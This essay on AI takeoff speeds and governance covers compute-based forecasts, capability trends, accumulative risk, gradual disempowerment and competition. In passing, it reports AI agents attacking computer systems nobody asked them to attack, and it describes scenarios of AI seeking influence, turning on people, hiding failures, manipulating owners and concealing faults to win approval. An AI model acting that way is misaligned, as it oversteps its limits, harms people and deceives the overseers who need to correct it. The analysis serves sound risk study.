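# Governance and Safety Strategy for a Gradual AI Takeoff

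## What a gradual takeoff is and how fast AI is moving

An AI takeoff is the transition from today's AI to transformative AI, meaning systems that would change economic and social life about as deeply as the industrial revolution did. A gradual takeoff takes years and involves many intermediate systems. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "takeoff" for the interval between artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do whatever a human mind can do, and superintelligence, which far exceeds any person.

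Arguments about takeoff often mix up its arrival date, duration and smoothness. The arrival date, usually discussed as "timelines", is the year in which transformative AI appears. Duration is how long the transition then lasts. Smoothness is whether capability (what a system can do, not how many people use it) rises without sudden jumps. People who agree on the arrival date can still disagree about the other two. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggests that many people who worry little about AI now expect AGI within ten years, but think it will take very long to change the physical world. On the essay's "fast" view, AI that fully automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months. On its "slow" view, the feedback loop also needs robots, factories and chip plants, so it builds more gradually, but the world still becomes unrecognisable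 within years of science being automated.

Smooth growth is easy to mistake for slow growth because people picture a gentle slope when they hear "smooth". A quantity that grows steadily at tenfold a year is a thousand times larger after three years without ever jumping, so a government that watches only for sudden jumps could miss all of that growth.

### Two older definitions

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed measuring takeoff by world output. A takeoff counts as slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% annual growth. The world economy normally grows at around 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be the fastest sustained growth in history, and even faster growth would follow.

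This definition is convenient because statisticians already measure output. Its weakness is that output lags behind capability, since firms need time to buy machines and reorganise around them. A technical lead can decide a political or military contest much sooner. By 1700, for example, European powers dominated the oceans and ruled much of the Americas, but world output did not start to climb steeply until the nineteenth century.

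Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff more directly by what AI could do, whether or not anyone was using it. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, takeoff runs from AI that can automate 20% of economic tasks to AI that can automate all of them, with each task weighted by its share of the economy in 2022.

### Davidson's calculation

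The calculation uses "effective compute", which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that needs half as much computation for the same result doubles effective compute. Davidson estimates how much more effective compute the 100% system needs than the 20% system (the "difficulty gap") and how fast developers add it each year. He measures both in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so dividing the gap by the yearly increase gives the number of years between the two systems.

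Davidson estimates the speed by starting from the preceding decade. Spending on the largest training runs added about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, cheaper computation added 0.1 and better algorithms added 0.4, for a total of 1.0. While AI crosses the gap, he expects the contribution from spending to fall to 0.3 as budgets and chip supplies run into limits. He expects AI's help with research to raise the contribution from cheaper computation to 0.2 and from better algorithms to 0.8. The total would then be 1.3, or growth of about twentyfold a year.

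| Case | Difficulty gap (orders of magnitude) | Speed (orders of magnitude a year) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | half a year |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 years |

The median case is 2.7 years, which Davidson rounds to three. The longest duration is 32 times the shortest. Most of that spread comes from the gap, which varies by a factor of eight, while the speed varies by a factor of four. The gap is also harder to observe than the speed. As evidence for a small gap, Davidson notes that brain size seems to matter a lot to intelligence in humans and animals, and that automating just a fifth of a job is difficult in practice. The huge variety of tasks in the economy, some far better suited to AI than others, is evidence for a large gap.

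Davidson notes that "no discontinuities are baked into the model", yet its estimate is still three years. The model ignores limits on training data and assumes no lag between developing a system and deploying it. It also assumes continuous improvement, so it is not evidence that improvement will be continuous.

The length of a takeoff depends on how it is defined. Davidson guesses that going from full automation to superintelligence would more likely than not take less than a year. If so, the same scenario is a three-year takeoff by Davidson's measure but lasts less than a year by Bostrom's.

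More recent estimates of the speed are, if anything, a little higher. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates the yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying gains of 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 from investment and 3 from algorithms. The result is 11.25, which the report rounds down to ten, Davidson's figure for the earlier decade. But the report also cites an estimate of sixfold yearly gains from algorithms. With that figure, effective compute would grow about 22-fold a year, or 1.35 orders of magnitude, slightly above the rate Davidson expected only once AI was automating a fifth of the economy's tasks.

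### Current readings of speed

Effective compute measures an input to AI development, while the usual summary of results is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI builds the index by combining scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) on a single scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model.

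The newest score is above that trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on November 9, 2026, compared with a previous high of 169. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to record-setting models up to June, gives about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. The model's score is therefore about five months ahead of trend and at the top of that interval. Bogaart et al. call it "just one data point", which seems right.

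Growth in AI hardware, by contrast, has slowed. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its findings, reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, because newer chips have improved more at that kind of work than in raw speed. Better methods are the obvious candidate to explain why test scores have risen faster while hardware growth has slowed, and the developers say that AI now supplies many of those methods.

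Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models of the day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the strongest claim that AI progress is speeding up, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and proposed deliberately pacing the frontier in response.

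METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then provided an outside check. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate of the speed-up as 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every other developer's models lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because it tunes its models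 less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. They also thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, which does not fit well with the idea that AI-assisted research took over in the summer of 2026. The acceleration looks real, but its start date and causes are much less certain.

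Outsiders cannot easily determine how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, because the company redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, using the private version of the same document, calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator. The public text gave little indication that the figure was so close to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

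### Whether the present takeoff is gradual

AI progress so far looks like a gradual transition through many intermediate systems. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models in turn held the top score among reasoning models, and a straight line fits their record scores well. From January 2025 to June 2026, no new record beat the last by much more than three points, but Claude Fable 5.2 then beat the standing record by five in November.

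High scores also overstate what the models can do at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Some writers go further and expect AI to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt. Genewein and colleagues take this possibility seriously.

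There is also evidence, however, that AI progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures of capability, fitting each curve to earlier data and scoring its predictions of later data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, built from a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that did accelerate focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models by trial and error. METR's finding also concerns well-specified tasks, so it provides little evidence that the speed-up extends to messier work.

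The curves are also a limited guide to what comes next, because a few years of data are not enough to distinguish a straight line from the early part of a much steeper curve. Epoch AI found that several faster-than-linear curves also predicted each individual measure well. A loop in which AI improves AI could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate rises with the level reached. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to bend any such curve into an S-shape eventually, but nobody knows where the friction sets in.

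A more basic difficulty, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, is that AI capability has no true unit. A rise from 140 to 150 on a capability index is not necessarily the same improvement as a rise from 160 to 170, whereas a degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. The choice of scale also changes how fast progress appears on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI plots the logarithm of this length, which shows steady progress as a straight line, but plotting the hours themselves for the same models gives a curve that rises ever more steeply.

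Other measures are also incomplete. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, which contributed to the jump in reasoning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and where the computing power goes. Those figures are more direct evidence of whether a feedback loop has started, but they come from inside the companies.

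By the definition used here, the current transition has been gradual so far, because it has taken years and passed through identifiable intermediate systems. It has also sped up. It is still unclear how long it will last, and Davidson's range of half a year to sixteen years has not obviously narrowed.

### Capability, diffusion and effects

Even if we knew how fast AI capabilities would grow, we would not know how quickly people would feel the change. Davidson distinguishes a capabilities takeoff from an impact takeoff, the rate at which AI's influence on the world grows. Diffusion, the spread of AI through users, firms, states and cheaper or open models, comes between the two. Adoption figures measure diffusion and can stay modest while capabilities grow quickly.

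AI capabilities can also keep spreading after progress at the frontier stalls. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, even without further breakthroughs. Some dangerous abilities are already cheap. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Such attacks previously required considerable expertise or special access to frontier models.

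Social effects may lag behind both, or arrive all at once. A firm may have a capable system for years before it reorganises around it, whereas one criminal group with a cheap model can do harm within a week. This matters for warning shots, which are AI incidents serious enough to reveal a larger danger but not catastrophic themselves. Davidson expects a faster takeoff to bring fewer warning shots, and so less consensus and worse coordination. Amodei sees a 2026 incident as a warning shot. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm, more capable but no better aligned, could take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers.

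## Theories of how small changes add up to catastrophe

A gradual takeoff could end badly without any moment when it was obvious that something had gone wrong, as it would be if a swarm of AI agents took over the internet, which Amodei fears. Accumulative risk is the danger that many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human participation that these institutions relied on. Neither theory requires a superintelligence that turns on its makers, so both apply even if AI only improves steadily for years.

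### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. On the decisive route, AI causes "abrupt large-scale events" that lead directly to one of these outcomes. The usual example is a superintelligence that seizes the world's resources to make paperclips. On the accumulative route, the catastrophe results from "a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time". Together, these disruptions weaken society's ability to absorb harm and recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

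Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another, to explain how small disturbances can lead to catastrophe. A disturbance in one part spreads to others through the connections between them. It grows if failures overload other parts or if its effects feed back into its cause. For instance, a small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses across a financial market. Past some threshold, the whole system changes state, as a glass does when it shatters under rising pressure.

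She applies this to the economy, politics and the military. In politics, a government might expand AI surveillance and respond to citizens' resistance with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time. A superintelligence could disrupt all three areas at once. On the accumulative route, many separate AI systems each disrupt a few parts of society, and their effects combine. Society also becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the instability than to fade.

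Her main illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash markets that AI trading had already made unstable, and riots follow. Distrust hampers every attempt to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Because the trigger is itself a large shock, it is difficult to tell how much of the collapse the earlier damage explains.

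Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but the world recovered from it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that we need separate evidence to conclude that a collapse is permanent. Even a society that has not recovered after a century might still do so later.

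*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea of accumulation on a much smaller scale, to repeated everyday conversations with chatbots. The harms from these conversations may attract little attention because there is no single event to picture. The paper presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that such harm is happening.

### Gradual disempowerment

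A society could also lose control of its future without collapsing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them, through votes, strikes, boycotts and choices about what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, and armies need soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit et al. think this dependence may matter more than deliberate control, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. Both control and dependence weaken as AI takes over human work and thought.

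In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. People can buy things mainly because they earn wages. If AI does the work, those wages disappear, and without large-scale redistribution businesses have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Firms that insist on close human oversight become slower and more expensive than their rivals. Workers also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes those jobs easier to automate. In the paper's simplified projection, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so several years of rising pay would not show that workers were safe.

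The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that badly harmed its followers tended to die out with them. AI could remove this limit by producing, spreading and even consuming culture. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and these posts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little damage, but it shows that machines can help preserve a piece of culture.

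Kulveit et al. argue that harm can spread through the connections between the economy, culture and the state, so these systems may not keep one another in check. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes. AI companies could likewise use their growing wealth to win support for more automation, which would make them wealthier still.

The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay prosperous but have less and less say over where society is going. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The paper's warning about extinction depends on the absolute case. It describes several ways prosperous people could become deprived, but its argument that any of these will happen is weaker than its argument for relative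 disempowerment.

Writers sometimes merge gradual disempowerment with Kasirzadeh's theory of accumulative risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines "gradual or accumulative loss of control" as a build-up of disruptions that ends with a critical event, but its model of the process runs from general-purpose AI to lost jobs to lost autonomy and includes no critical event. The difference matters because accumulative risk ends in a visible breakdown, while gradual disempowerment could end in a rich and orderly society that people no longer control.

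### A state that no longer needs its workers' taxes

Government revenue is the clearest example. Suppose wages make up 60% of national income and the state taxes all income at 30%. A policy that raises wages by 10%, such as better schooling, would add revenue worth 1.8% of national income. If AI reduces the wage share to 6%, the same policy would add only 0.18%. The government may still want to educate its citizens, but its financial incentive to do so would be a tenth as large.

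The government then taxes AI profits and pays an income to people who have lost their jobs. This protects their living standards but makes them dependent on a state that used to depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden" because people have made up for their weaker economic position by relying more on the state. Meanwhile, AI surveillance and automated security forces reduce the government's need for police and soldiers who might refuse an order. Elections continue, but the government risks less by ignoring the results. The firms that now pay most of the tax also have more influence over it.

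The closest real-world comparison is the "rentier state", which gets most of its income from sources such as oil instead of taxes on its people. Kulveit et al. note that citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, while the government can use its wealth to keep elites and the military loyal. *Position* (2026) makes the same comparison and argues that governments should adopt a "token tax" on AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax would help pay for redistribution, but it would also add to the original problem by making the state more dependent on AI revenue.

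Oil states are an imperfect guide. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a windfall. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff the government. No oil state has come close to doing without human labour, so AI could put institutions under more strain than oil ever has. Citizens of several Gulf states live comfortably but have little political power, which fits relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment.

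Formal models have begun to make parts of the argument more precise. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as the share of all labour income that goes to people:

$$P = \frac{E_{\text{human}}}{E_{\text{human}} + E_{\text{AGI}}}$$

Here *P* is human economic power, and each *E* is total earnings (the wage multiplied by the amount of labour). If people earn $60 billion and AI labour earns $40 billion, human economic power is 60%. The model assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AI labour grows, so it cannot show that they will. It also leaves out income from shares and pensions, which would matter a great deal if many people owned part of the AI economy.

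In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI improves smoothly but can replace workers either gradually or suddenly. Firms may reduce their human staff little by little, or firms that employ people may survive until all-AI production becomes cheaper and then lose the whole industry to it. Gradual replacement can also become sudden as AI improves. If the model is right, employment figures could look healthy until shortly before they collapsed.

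### Competition as the common cause

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) offers an explanation for why people would go along with any of this. It describes structural risk, which is harm that arises from how technology changes people's incentives and relations. Discussions of accidents and misuse usually focus on the last person or machine in the chain of causes, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask what put them in that position. Some historians argue, for example, that Europe's railways helped cause the First World War, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. On this account, the railways' interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

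AI could create similar pressure between nuclear powers, even without controlling any weapons. If it helped one country track another's missile submarines, the second country might escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to retaliate.

Existing pressures can also make AI itself less safe. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although early commentary had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures.

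Almost any accident has some structural cause, so the category of structural risk is loose. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that the category could be limited to risks where structural causes are especially important, but that its boundaries would then be vague. The idea is more useful as a reminder to look further back for causes than as a way of sorting risks.

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes what this pressure might lead to. Machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly. It can find out by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help to create the society Bob wants. Institutions would therefore use AI to pursue measurable proxies for what they care about. A police force might use it to reduce reported crime and public complaints, which powerful AI could eventually do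 by hiding failures and intimidating people who complain.

At first, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Later the system would become too complicated for them to repair without AI, which would itself be pursuing some measurable goal. Christiano thinks there might never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

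The second half of the essay describes a more violent failure. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well only as long as that brings them more of it. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then make many of them fail or turn on people at once, when society is too dependent on them to recover. Like Kasirzadeh's theory, this involves growing fragility and a trigger, but here some of the systems benefit from the collapse. Christiano adds that if society is good at fixing small failures, it may never have a medium-sized one that serves as a warning.

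Competition is the main cause of catastrophe in both halves of Christiano's essay and in gradual disempowerment. In each, a company or country that slows down loses ground to those that don't. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the former US defence official Bob Work, who expected America to accept autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from their speed. Competition is less central to accumulative risk, since crime, propaganda and poor security could cause much of the damage without it.

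### Whether aligned AI would protect people

If developers learn to build AI that reliably does what its user wants, ordinary people could have advisers as good as any lobbyist's, able to spot a loss of influence early and help them organise against it. This may be the most hopeful objection to these theories, but it applies to some more than others.

It weakens Christiano's scenarios most, because he presents them as the result of failing to make AI try to do what people intend. It weakens Kasirzadeh's much less, because criminals, propagandists and repressive governments could all do harm with perfectly obedient AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from human interests even while every AI system follows its instructions. For example, an honest AI adviser might tell a factory owner that the business will fail unless it replaces its workers. That advice could be correct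 for every owner who receives it, but if they all follow it, workers in general could lose their bargaining power.

Better advice could help people cooperate, even though it doesn't give them more to bargain with. Kulveit et al. themselves recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and tools for collective bargaining. If such tools made large agreements much easier to reach and enforce, they would weaken the competitive pressure on which the theory depends. It is unclear whether the tools would be ready in time, and whether ordinary people would get versions as good as those available to large firms.

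### Whether voters and owners would stay in control

Another objection is that the law already puts people in charge. Voters choose governments, shareholders own companies, and neither group loses its rights because AI does the work. Christiano answers that owners might be surrounded by AI advisers that manipulate them into thinking they have an effect on the world. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI to write laws and explain existing ones, so politicians would formally make decisions they could hardly assess.

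They also cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is good evidence that property does not guarantee influence in a fast-growing economy. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example has little bearing on whether people in general would lose power to AI.

Legal control is probably most useful early on. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a society that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers would have no alternative to them, and that the workers could stop any attempt to reverse the change. Today's governments are far from that point. They can still limit what they delegate to AI, and people still carry out their orders.

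The most detailed recent critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe a society that slides towards disaster with little opposition. The feedback loops in their accounts only make things worse, Jedlička writes, although new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers drew attention to their demands on AI by striking in 2023. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ. Fear of advanced AI might even cause a political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

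The criticism is fair, if a little overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit et al. discuss protest but expect AI-equipped security forces to make it less effective. Jedlička's own examples are mixed, since he concedes that the early machine-breakers often had only a brief impact. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so resistance should be strongest while AI still depends on human labour. That makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, though Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end there.

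### Thresholds and tests

None of these theories specifies how much damage is too much. Kasirzadeh says thresholds are crucial but leaves their values for later work, and Kulveit and colleagues list finding them as a research priority. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but they say the scale is not calibrated. The scale also does not specify whose influence counts.

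Without thresholds, the theories are hard to prove wrong. Both economic decline and prosperity would fit the theory of gradual disempowerment, since prosperity could mask a loss of influence. Even a forecast with dates may not help much. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 40% chance that between 2030 and 2040 humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. People could disagree throughout that decade about whether humanity was losing control.

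Kasirzadeh considers the related objection that accumulative risk is too complex to track. She replies that the complexity is realistic and that better monitoring and computer simulations would help. Realism is a reason to study the theory, but it doesn't make it testable. Sienicki and Sienicki make the more practical suggestion of treating each step as a separate claim. Evidence that AI replaces workers does not show that governments will stop listening to them, and even if governments did stop, that would not show the change is permanent.

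The early steps are testable. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of GDP, AI's share as a separate category, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture comes from AI. If labour's share fell sharply but governments remained just as responsive to voters, that would count against the theory. Researchers have also started looking for loss of autonomy in individual chatbot conversations, as in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), though this doesn't show whether a whole society is losing control.

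### What the theories recommend

Kasirzadeh wants two kinds of oversight. International bodies would guard against decisive risk by watching the most advanced AI projects and coordinating emergency responses. For accumulative risk, regulators would each monitor their own sector and share what they found, much as financial regulators look for risks that build up across many banks. She also argues that researchers should stop treating social harms such as fraud and surveillance as a separate subject from existential risk, since these harms could lead to an existential catastrophe.

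Besides measurement, Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting AI's influence. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to support human participation in important sectors. Faster, more representative democratic processes and rules that keep AI's work understandable could increase people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues also call for research into "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human interests.

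Limits on AI sacrifice some of its benefits, so companies have a reason to evade them, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind countries where people have less power. Kulveit et al. therefore regard such limits mostly as stopgaps and write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe are somewhat more hopeful about cooperation. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as cases where rival countries recognised a shared danger and agreed to limit it.

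## Arguments about what extra time is worth

Treaties like the Montreal Protocol take years to negotiate, and a gradual takeoff might provide those years. It would also give rivals time to catch up and everyone else time to become dependent on AI. Whether a slower transition is safer depends on whether governments can reach agreements faster than rivals catch up and dependence grows.

### The case for a slower transition

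The basic case comes from an early essay by Cotton-Barratt and Ord. Safety researchers who work before anyone knows what advanced AI will look like may be solving the wrong problem. In a slow takeoff they could study something close to the real system, which might make their work several times more valuable. The danger would also look imminent to far more people. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine public support at least as strong as that for work on climate change, and perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work. Some research has to happen in sequence, so adding researchers won't speed it up proportionally, but a slower takeoff leaves more time for that work too.

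The multipliers are guesses, but the mechanism is plausible. If a company's customer-service AI lies to customers, the company has a commercial reason to find out why, regardless of what its managers think about superintelligence.

A 2023 essay, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, reconstructs the thinking of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its two writers had no connection to OpenAI and were not fully convinced by the argument. They add that progress should be smooth as well as slow. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, developers can use one generation to help check the next, whereas a large jump could defeat their existing safeguards. A slow, smooth takeoff also gives governments and the public several chances to adapt, since governments usually respond to a technology after it appears and ordinary people need practice to learn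 how AI can mislead them.

The essay's most contentious claim is that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, so it could make sense to start takeoff sooner if it then goes more slowly. The reason is "compute overhang", computing power that developers could use to build stronger AI but haven't yet. If they pause while chip factories keep running, their AI may improve abruptly when they resume. One reader of the essay guessed that a six-month pause now would mean three fewer months during takeoff. If so, the pause does more harm than good whenever a month during takeoff is worth more than twice as much as a month now, and another reader put the ratio at ten. Neither estimate is well supported. A third reader objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. A company that hurries now might therefore lose the early months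 without gaining any later.

### Which work becomes most useful

Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend pushing for a slow takeoff but aiming technical research at a fast one, because much less safety work would get done in a fast takeoff and each extra piece would count for more. The two aims can conflict. For example, AI modelled closely on the brain might be very hard to understand, which would be bad in a fast takeoff. But it might also be hard for such an AI to improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely.

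In a gradual takeoff, companies will do much of the obvious safety work for their own reasons. For instance, they will use current models to help evaluate new ones because it is convenient. People worried about catastrophe can contribute more by working out where the obvious methods will fail, or which faults customers will never complain about. They also have to care more about the expense and delay that a safety method adds. Competing firms might all adopt a method that adds 1% to the cost of training, but few would adopt one that needs a hundred times as much computation and three more years of testing.

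A gradual takeoff isn't a reason to postpone the hard research. A ten-year takeoff is still too fast if solving the safety problem takes eleven years. If some approach to AI can't be made safe, it is much better to find out before an industry depends on it.

### The case against

A slow takeoff gives more companies and states time to reach dangerous capabilities, a drawback acknowledged in the 2023 essay. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. With ten developers, the total risk would be nearly 10%. Cotton-Barratt and Ord see some advantages in having many developers, since the balance of power would change less and the world would depend less on any single AI system, but they think it is unclear whether this is better overall.

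A slow takeoff also gives competition more time to wear down caution. A small laboratory might agree to spend 10% more on safety, but a trillion-dollar company has shareholders who will ask what they get for the money. However, the extra time allows for small accidents that frighten customers and regulators, which gives companies a reason to be careful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the balance between speed and safety depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as technology. The same ten years could therefore be much safer in one industry than in another.

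Extra time gained by pausing can leave a leading country with less time to respond to a rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country whose AI is six months behind the leader's and which initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower loses that source of progress and needs twelve months to catch up. But if both countries pause and keep installing chips, a follower that secretly restarts after two years needs only 5.7 months. The capability gap is the same in both cases, but in the second the leader has about half as long to notice and react. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real country.

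The most direct objection to the case for slowness is that weaker systems may not reveal the problems that matter. Developers fix the faults that users notice. If a social media feed is full of clickbait, users complain and the company changes it, but they may be perfectly happy with a feed that shows them only opinions they already hold. Training AI on human approval has the same weakness, because a model can win approval by hiding its faults. After ten years of such fixes, people might trust their AI systems much more even though the worst faults remained, unnoticed until a system was capable enough to act on them.

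Widely used systems get a lot of scrutiny, and people have noticed plenty of faults that no individual user complained about. So we should learn something from weak systems, but their good behaviour is limited evidence about much stronger ones. Years without a catastrophe could also make warnings less credible. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worries that if calls for a pause go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, people will stop listening to those who gave the warning, even if the danger was real.

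### The Collingridge dilemma

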